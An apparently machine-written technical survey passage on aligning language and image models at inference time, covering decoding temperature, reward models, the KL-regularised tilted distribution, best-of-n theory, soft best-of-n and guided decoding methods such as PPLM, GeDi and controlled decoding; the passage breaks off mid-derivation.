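# Aligning language and image models at inference time: sampling, reranking, guided decoding and prompts

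## What it means to align a model's outputs without changing its weights

Inference-time alignment methods bring the outputs of a language or image model closer to what people want without changing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are learned in training and determine how the model responds to any input. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which changes the weights. Inference-time methods act when the model runs. They may draw several outputs and keep one, shift the probability of each word as the model writes it, or place instructions and examples before the user's request. The unmodified model that supplies the outputs is called the reference model, written π_ref. It may be a base model, trained only to predict text, or a model already tuned to follow instructions.

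Alignment through training and alignment at inference time grew out of the same research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human preferences between stretches of play, and others applied the idea to summarising text and following instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard training recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The simplest inference-time method, best-of-n (draw n outputs, score each, return the highest-scoring one), has been used in language modelling for about as long. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites uses of it from 2020 and 2021. Researchers have combined the two approaches ever since. Meta, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs selected by best-of-n.

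### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the network condenses the prompt and everything written so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. A final layer with weights W and offsets b then computes W·h + b, which gives one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. A setting called temperature, τ, divides the scores beforehand:

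q(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ_u exp(s(u)/τ)

where s(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text, usually by drawing a token at random from q, appending it and starting again.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with logits 3, 2 and 0. The probabilities at three temperatures are as follows.

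| Temperature | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The model is the same in every row, but token c is sampled about 56 times as often at temperature 2 as at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of sampling token a approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding.

Two common rules cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2 and temperature 1, this removes token c and gives a and b probabilities of 73% and 27%. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the model is more confident. In the middle row, p = 0.9 keeps a and b, while p = 0.7 keeps only a. Ji and colleagues show that all these rules solve the same problem, which is to choose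 the distribution that maximizes expected score minus a penalty on its shape, subject to limits on which tokens may appear. If the penalty is negative entropy, the solution is the softmax, and the weight on the penalty is the temperature. Alignment has an objective of the same form, with whole responses in place of tokens.

### Reward models, and what training does with them

To select or steer by quality, a program needs a number that stands for quality. A reward model supplies one. It is typically a language model with an added output layer that gives a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Developers fit it to comparisons, in which a person (or another model) has read two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

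P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting minimises −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) over the collected pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 contributes a loss of 0.13, compared with 2.13 if the model ranks it incorrectly by the same margin. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

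A single score per response also forces preferences into a consistent ranking. If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) criticize existing inference-time methods for this and instead seek the equilibrium of a game between two competing response policies. More generally, the score is a proxy for what people want, and raising it can eventually lower true quality, a problem known as reward hacking.

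Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) samples responses from the model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for diverging from π_ref. Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adjusts the weights directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

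### The objective that the methods share

The penalty in RLHF is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to responses, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose π_ref gives two answers equal probability. A policy that always returns one of them has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The objective is then to find the π that maximises

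E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of each nat. Beirami and colleagues place reinforcement learning, DPO and several decoding methods under this one formula. The penalty has two purposes. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves abilities that the reward does not measure.

The best possible π has an exact form. Define

π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

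Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π_tilt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Put this in place of r in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_tilt)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_tilt.

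This is the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and one has a reward one point higher, the odds in its favour are 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

The tilted distribution is hard to sample from even when its formula is known, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of a hundred tokens. Every method discussed here therefore avoids computing that sum. Training approximates the tilted distribution once, in new weights, for one reward and one β. Inference-time methods approximate it for each prompt and can switch to another r or β between requests. Some of them cannot produce it even in principle. For example, *Minimally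 Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) covers an intervention that adds a vector to the hidden state at each position, and such additions generally cannot produce the tilted distribution.

### Coverage

What these methods can achieve depends on the reference model's coverage, which is the probability it already gives to good answers. If good answers to a prompt have a total probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that n independent samples include at least one is 1 − 0.999^n. This is 63% for a thousand samples and 95% for about 3,000. If the probability is 1 in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million samples. The method must also pick out the good answer from the rest.

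*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. It also showed that the usual measure of a base model, how well it predicts text, can mislead. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's coverage could get worse during training even as its fit to the data kept improving.

Poor coverage also makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by a coefficient C, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from a good policy π. In the example above, a policy that draws only the good answers, in their original proportions, has C = 1,000. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. They proved that for any inference-time method, there are cases where the result falls short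 of the good policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), however many samples the method draws. If good answers become a hundred times rarer and ε² stays the same, this minimum shortfall grows tenfold.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Several groups of researchers hold that work at inference time can replace much of the training. Some favour selection methods such as best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning between win rate (the share of comparisons a method's output wins) and KL divergence. Others argue that selection can only return what the reference model happens to produce, so they prefer to guide the text as it is generated. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) does this by inserting a few tokens, chosen with the reward model's gradients, to steer the text that follows. A third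 group tries to sample from the tilted distribution itself. The method in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) converges on that distribution for each prompt as computation increases.

Other methods approximate the effect of tuning by adding and subtracting the logits of several models, so that a small tuned model can steer a large untuned one. A related technique, decoding-time realignment, changes the strength of the KL penalty while the model runs. Liu and colleagues developed it for language models in 2024, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends it to image generators. Prompting methods need no reward model. They are based on the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use. If so, well-chosen instructions and examples might be enough.

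Lambert rejects that idea, noting that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems score higher across a range of reasoning tests. Lambert considers RLHF and related methods stages that "cannot be easily dispensed with". In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The gain is large, but the original model already covered the answer well enough that 75 samples and a perfect checker would have found it 95% of the time. Neither reward brought the answer back when its rate had first been suppressed to 0%. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, concludes that whether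 training adds abilities or amplifies existing ones depends on the base model, particularly on whether it can already carry out the separate steps of a solution it never produces whole.

There is some direct evidence that the gap can close. On three datasets, Hosseini and colleagues found that their two inference-time methods far outperformed the reference model and approached the performance of fine-tuned models. The sides also differ on four other points.

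One question is how far a flawed reward model can be relied on. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in response that win rate is a better measure than expected true reward, and that by this measure the earlier alternatives, rather than best-of-n, are suboptimal.

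Safety is also a concern. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on preference training, lists greater vulnerability to attack among the drawbacks of inference-time methods. Behaviour trained into the weights also has to hold up against attackers and users who change the temperature.

The sides also disagree over who should set the balance between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Training fixes this balance in advance, typically by averaging many people's preferences into one model, which is a central complaint in *Sample, Don't Search*. Decoding-time control could let users choose, though *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the balance from a safety constraint to avoid tuning it by hand.

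Training is expensive, especially for larger models, and must be repeated for each new model. Decoding-time methods avoid this expense but often add computation to every response and can make the answers less useful, according to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026). Which approach is cheaper depends largely on how many responses the model will generate.

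## The case for drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n samples n answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It works with any model that developers can sample from, even without access to the weights or token probabilities. If people's preferences change, developers have to update only the reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts this among the method's main advantages over training.

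To keep the theory simple, the results below assume that a better answer always gets a higher reward. Real reward models make mistakes, so the chosen answers can get worse once n, the number of answers drawn, passes some value.

### Early use on summaries and web research

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human comparisons. They also used a simpler method, best-of-n, in which they drew n summaries from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones and kept the summary with the highest reward score. They described this as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They used the selected summaries, with n between 8 and 512, to collect more comparisons for the reward model, and raised n to 2,048 in a separate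 test. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, human labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the model trained by reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model in KL divergence.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied selection to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and quoting sources. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, the figure was 58%. People also preferred the selected answers to those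 of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to selection brought little further benefit.

Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why selection did better. It let the model visit many more websites and then evaluate the results in hindsight. The reward model had been trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been more reliable on those than on the output of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning. But the two methods did not use equal amounts of computing, since best-of-64 ran 64 browsing sessions for each question. For a fixed computing budget, drawing a moderate number of answers worked best: 4 for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for the largest. The experiment also predates the reinforcement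 learning on mathematics problems that Lambert cites in favour of training.

The same work gave a way to measure best-of-n for many values of n at once with little computation. Researchers draw a single pool of N answers and sort them by score. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom is the best of a random subset of n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the ways to choose the other n−1 members from the i−1 answers below it. In a pool of five with n = 2, for example, the top answer is the best in 4 of the 10 possible pairs, and the next three are the best in 3, 2 and 1. Weighting each answer's quality by this probability gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-n quality for any n up to N. Nakano and colleagues measured quality with a second reward model, trained on separate data, and its predictions matched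 human preferences well up to n = 64.

### The distribution of the chosen answer

Best-of-n produces answers from a new distribution, π_n, which has an exact formula. For an answer y, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all n score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the highest score in the batch is exactly the score of y. If no two different answers have the same score, the program then returns y, so

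π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Beirami and colleagues proved this for any model with a finite number of possible answers. In one of their examples, the reference model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. The formula gives these results.

| n | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
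| 16 | under 0.1% | 18.5% | 81.5% |

The middle answer becomes more likely at first, because it beats the worst one, and then less likely as larger batches include the best answer more often. The coverage limit applies here too. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, because its chance of appearing at all among n draws is at most n times its original probability.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, leaves π_n unchanged. The tilted distribution also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

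### How far selection moves the model, and how often it wins

Suppose that the model has very many possible answers, each of them rare, and that no two tie. If y is a draw from π_ref, then u = F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the density at u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the chosen answers. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so

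KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives this derivation and restricts it to rewards without ties. Stiennon and colleagues used the formula as an exact value, as did many later papers, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound.

A fair coin shows the difference. Let the model output heads or tails with equal probability, and let heads have the higher reward. Best-of-4 returns tails only if all four tosses are tails, which has probability 1/16. The true KL divergence is therefore

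(15/16)·log((15/16)/(1/2)) + (1/16)·log((1/16)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.46 nats

while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows the formula increases without limit, but the true value never passes log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the divergence of a coin that always lands heads.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the win rate of best-of-n against the reference model is at most n/(n+1). Suppose we draw n+1 answers from π_ref and give n to best-of-n and one to its opponent. Without ties, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Ties count as half a win and can reduce the win rate below this value. The table gives both bounds next to the true values for the coin.

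| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Upper bound on win rate | True KL, fair coin | True win rate, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 0.69 | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 75.0% |

The coin's win rate stops at 75% because the reference model also produces heads half the time, and then the two tie.

The bounds are close to the truth when every answer is rare. If no answer has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.001 nats for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already loose at about n = 20 for prompts such as a question about the capital of France. Ties for the top score also limit how far best-of-n can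 move from the original distribution. If 25 answers in a pool of 100 equally likely ones share the top score, the limit is log(100/25), or 1.39 nats, however large n is.

The error in the formula makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Published graphs of reward against KL divergence overstated how far selection had moved the model, so the real trade-off is at least as good as the one they show. For a better estimate, Beirami and colleagues take the probability ε that π_ref gives to the chosen answer and compute

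(1−ε)^n·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)^n]·log([1−(1−ε)^n]/ε)

For four tosses of the coin, the estimate is 0.50 nats and the true divergence is 0.46. The estimate provably never exceeds the old formula. It is also conjectured never to fall below the true divergence on average, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

The win-rate bound has a narrower meaning than the human preference figures from 2021, because an answer wins in the theory if the reward used for selection scores it higher. For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%, whereas people preferred the best of 64 web answers only 68% of the time. Errors in the reward model explain part of that difference, but human judgement also varies. The labellers employed by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on only 72% of the comparisons in the training data, so individual labellers would often disagree with even a perfect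 ranking.

The KL bound also grows slowly, by at most about 0.69 nats each time n doubles. The larger of the two final models that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had moved 14 nats from its starting point. Selection would need more than three million draws per prompt to move that far. This limited movement is a weakness if good answers are very rare under π_ref, but it helps if the aim is to keep abilities that the reward does not measure.

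Another way to select is to keep drawing until an answer reaches a fixed score, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a single draw succeeds with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average, moves the model log(1/w) nats and wins 1 − w/2 of comparisons. With w = 1/4, it takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but it moves the model 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. If the threshold is lowered until the divergence is also 0.64 nats, the win rate drops to about 74%. Rewind-and-repeat therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same divergence.

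### Why selection comes close to the tilted distribution

Best-of-n has no explicit KL penalty, yet it comes close to the tilted distribution, the optimum that reinforcement learning with such a penalty aims for. Part of the reason is visible in the formula for π_n. When answers are rare and do not tie, best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of y by n·F(y)^(n−1), so

π_n(y) ≈ π_ref(y)·n·exp((n−1)·log F(y))

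This is a tilted distribution with log F(y) as the reward and 1/(n−1) as β. For n = 4, an answer of median quality becomes half as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the best possible answer becomes 4 times as likely.

Win rate is the average of F(y) over the answers a policy gives, so the best policy for win rate tilts by F(y) rather than by its logarithm. In practice the two tilts give nearly the same win rate. At the 0.64 nats that best-of-4 uses, no policy can exceed a win rate of 80.4%, and best-of-4 reaches 80.0%. For n = 16 the difference is about 0.01 percentage points.

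If the goal is expected reward, the question is harder because the tilted distribution depends on the actual scores. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the two methods still converge when texts are long. They assume that a text's m tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution p, and that its reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The aligned model may diverge from the original by δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and n is set to exp(mδ).

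A random text of m tokens has token frequencies φ instead of p with probability roughly exp(−m·KL(φ ‖ p)). Among exp(mδ) draws, there will be texts with nearly every set of frequencies within δ nats of p, and almost none beyond. Best-of-n picks the text with the highest reward, so its token frequencies are those that maximise reward within δ nats. The tilted distribution maximises reward under the same KL constraint, so the two methods' rewards per token converge as texts get longer. Yang and colleagues also show that any policy that satisfies this constraint and comes within ε of the best expected reward is at most ε/β nats from the tilted distribution. Together, these results imply that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by text length, goes to zero.

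This theorem guarantees only that the divergence per token vanishes, not that the total over a long text does. The number of draws required also grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 draws and one of 200 tokens about 485 million.

For short texts, best-of-n and the tilted distribution can differ noticeably. In an example with two tokens and n = 2, the best token has a 20% chance of appearing in each position under π_ref, and best-of-n raises this to 33%. If the positions were independent, both would contain the best token 11% of the time, but the actual figure is 7.8%. A text with one excellent token is often selected without a second, so best-of-n makes the two less likely to occur together. The tilted distribution keeps the positions independent. But with randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, Yang and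 colleagues found that the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

The assumption of independent tokens is false for language, where each word depends on those before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) instead lets each token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, which makes the text a Markov chain, and lets the reward be a sum over adjacent steps of the chain. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence per token still goes to zero. The proof follows the same outline but counts transitions between states instead of single tokens.

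This removes the least realistic assumption about the model, since real language models also use a limited context. The assumption about the reward is still a serious restriction. The correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of an answer generally can't be written as a sum of local terms, as a repetition penalty can, and reward models usually compute a score from the whole response. The number of draws is also still exponential.

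Balasundaram and Rameshwar also studied single-step outputs, where text length cannot help. For rewards without ties, best-of-n equals the tilted distribution exactly if and only if the distance of the reward below its maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean (n−1)β. In that case log F(y) is a linear function of the reward, so tilting by either gives the same distribution. With a finite vocabulary, the match can be very close but not exact. For d equally likely tokens and a reward of the same form, the divergence is about n/(8(n−2)d²), or 0.00002 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

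*Sample, Don't Search* gives a rougher conversion between n and β. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution with β of about σ/√(2 log n), where σ reflects how widely rewards vary for a given prompt. By this approximation, halving β requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 16 draws to 65,536.

### Choosing in proportion to the reward

Plain best-of-n has only one setting, and it is a coarse one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second by changing the last step. Instead of always returning the highest-scoring answer, the program returns answer i with probability

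exp(r(x, y_i)/λ) / Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j)/λ)

where the sum runs over the n candidates. As λ approaches zero, this becomes plain best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform and the output follows π_ref.

As n increases with λ fixed, the output converges to the tilted distribution with β = λ. Dividing the sum in the denominator by n gives the average of exp(r/λ) over the n candidates drawn from π_ref. This average estimates the constant Z(x) in the tilted distribution and approaches it as n increases.

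The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ))/n

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. The shortfall in expected reward, as a share of the reward under the tilted distribution, also shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. No better rate for the divergence is possible in general. The constant depends heavily on λ, however. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes 139 draws at λ = 0.5 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. These are worst-case figures, but a small λ is also where developers want strong optimisation.

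For the fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails and λ = 1, the tilted distribution gives heads a probability of 73.1%. Soft best-of-n returns heads 67.8% of the time with 4 draws and 71.9% with 16. Plain best-of-4 overshoots, returning heads 93.8% of the time.

An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how plain selection can lose reward. Three answers have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the reference model and an average reward of 0.24. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence has an average reward of 0.32. The best answer's reward is five times the second's, but plain selection uses only the order of the rewards, so much of its divergence comes from making the second answer more likely. Best-of-4 still has the higher win rate, at 72% compared with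 67% for the tilted distribution.

Whether plain or soft best-of-n is better depends on whether the gaps between scores mean anything. Sriraman and Block doubt that they do when people have supplied only comparisons between pairs of answers. Such comparisons directly show which answer is better, but a true numerical reward may not exist beyond that ranking. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't affect plain best-of-n, but it makes soft best-of-n with the same λ behave quite differently. The Bradley–Terry model supports the opposite view, since it links a larger lead in score to a higher chance of being preferred. If the model fits the comparisons well, the gaps show how strong the preferences are, and plain best-of-n discards that information.

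## The case for guiding the model at each token

Best-of-n samples complete answers from the reference model and picks one, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence from that model. Guided decoding changes the next-token probabilities during generation, so it can move the output distribution far from the reference model's with a single sample. For example, shifting every next-token distribution by 0.1 nats adds up to 10 nats over 100 tokens. However, guided decoding has to score each token before the rest of the answer is written.

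### Steering with a classifier

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered the language model GPT-2 towards chosen topics and tones with a method named PPLM. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and let a classifier estimate p(a|x), the probability that x has an attribute a, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule, texts with the attribute follow

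p(x|a) ∝ p(x)·p(a|x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the tilted distribution for the reward log p(a|x) with β = 1.

PPLM approximates it by altering the model's record of the text so far, without changing the weights. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that stores lists of numbers (keys and values) for each earlier token. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through these lists. At each position, PPLM computes the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to the keys and values, which is the direction of change that raises the classifier's estimate fastest. It moves them a small step in that direction, repeats this 3 to 10 times and samples the next token from the altered predictions.

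Without constraints, these steps soon produce unnatural text that the classifier wrongly scores highly. PPLM therefore penalises the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions. It also samples from a blend of the two, proportional to p_altered^γ·p_original^(1−γ), with γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

Dathathri and colleagues steered the model with very small classifiers. For topics, they used a list of words and summed the probabilities the model gave each one as the next token. For sentiment, they trained a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Human raters judged the results of steering alone and of steering combined with reranking, which is best-of-n with the classifier's score as the reward.

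| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic task (1–5) | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The difference between the two tasks is consistent with the coverage limit. GPT-2 rarely produces text on a given topic without steering, so reranking had few on-topic samples to choose from, while steering quadrupled the share of on-topic text. GPT-2 produces strongly positive or negative text more often, and on that task reranking did as well as steering and gave more fluent results.

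PPLM can also steer away from an attribute. Using a toxicity classifier, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts that an attacker had optimised to provoke them. Results were mixed on three ordinary one-word prompts naming ethnic or religious groups. The rate fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

PPLM is slow because each token takes several forward and backward passes through the network. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured PPLM at 3.1 seconds per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. Their own method took 0.095 seconds.

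A simpler approach would multiply each candidate token's probability by p(a|x). An ordinary classifier, however, would have to read the text once for every token in the vocabulary, so 20,000 times or more per position. GeDi avoids this with a small language model that can write in two modes, such as non-toxic (c) and toxic (c̄), depending on a code at the start of the text. One pass in each mode gives the probability of every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns the pair into a classification. If the two modes are equally likely beforehand,

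P(c|y₁…y_t) = p(y₁…y_t|c) / [p(y₁…y_t|c) + p(y₁…y_t|c̄)]

The decoder multiplies the large model's probability for each token by P(c|·)^ω, with ω greater than 1. Suppose that at the first position the small model gives one word a probability of 2% in non-toxic mode and 0.5% in toxic mode, and gives another word 1% and 4%. Then P(c|·) is 0.8 for the first word and 0.2 for the second. At ω = 2, the odds of the first word against the second grow 16-fold. (GeDi also adjusts for length, which this example leaves out.)

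GeDi guides GPT-2 by comparing a small model's predictions in two modes, such as positive and negative tone, so whatever the modes have in common cancels out. In one experiment, the small model had learned tone from film reviews. When it continued the openings of book chapters by itself in positive mode, raters thought more than half of the passages resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2. GeDi also lowered GPT-2's average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality. DExperts later contrasted two small models in a similar way.

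FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, uses a classifier that predicts from a prefix (the beginning of a text) whether the finished text will have the attribute. In 2024 Khanov, Burapacheep and Li replaced the classifier with an ordinary reward model in a method named ARGS. It scores each likely next token z as

log π_ref(z|x, y₁…y_t) + r(x, y₁…y_t z)/β

and either takes the highest-scoring token or samples in proportion to the exponential of the score. This looks like the tilted distribution applied one token at a time, but r learned to score finished answers and here has to score unfinished ones.

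### Scoring a prefix by its expected reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, gave the score of a prefix a definite meaning. Their value function is the average final reward if π_ref writes the rest:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[r(x, y)], averaged over completions that π_ref writes after y₁…y_t

At each position, controlled decoding looks for the next-token distribution that maximises expected V minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. This is the usual objective with one token in place of a whole response, so the solution has the usual form:

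π(z|x, y₁…y_t) ∝ π_ref(z|x, y₁…y_t)·exp(V(x, y₁…y_t z)/β)

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with reference probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. If their values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and β is 0.25, the new probabilities are 27.5%, 50.0% and 22.5%.

Mudgal and colleagues trained V in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, samples responses from π_ref and compares the estimate at every prefix with the final reward:

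½·Σ_t (V(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x, y))²

A prefix whose completions are good half the time receives a target of 1 in some samples and 0 in others. The average minimises squared error, so V still converges to the expected reward, but the individual targets are noisy.

The second, CD-Q, relies on the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions. It minimises

½·Σ_t (V(x, y₁…y_t) − v_t)², with v_t = Σ_z π_ref(z|x, y₁…y_t)·V(x, y₁…y_t z)

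and sets v_t = r(x, y) when the response ends. Training treats v_t as a fixed target, although it comes from the current estimate of V. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, but it still needs π_ref to compute the averages.

The value function can also rank blocks of text. In blockwise best-of-K, the reference model generates K candidate continuations of M tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest V and repeats this until the answer ends. Each block adds at most log K − (K−1)/K nats of KL divergence. With three blocks and six candidates per block, the total is up to 2.88 nats, nearly the 2.93 nats of best-of-50, but the model generates only as much text as six full answers. A user can also start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate first.

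### Why expected reward is not the exact rule

Controlled decoding solves its own token-level objective exactly, but its output does not follow the tilted distribution over whole answers. Under that distribution, the probability of the next token z is the combined weight of every answer that continues with z. Adding up those weights gives

π_tilt(z|x, y₁…y_t) ∝ π_ref(z|x, y₁…y_t)·E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

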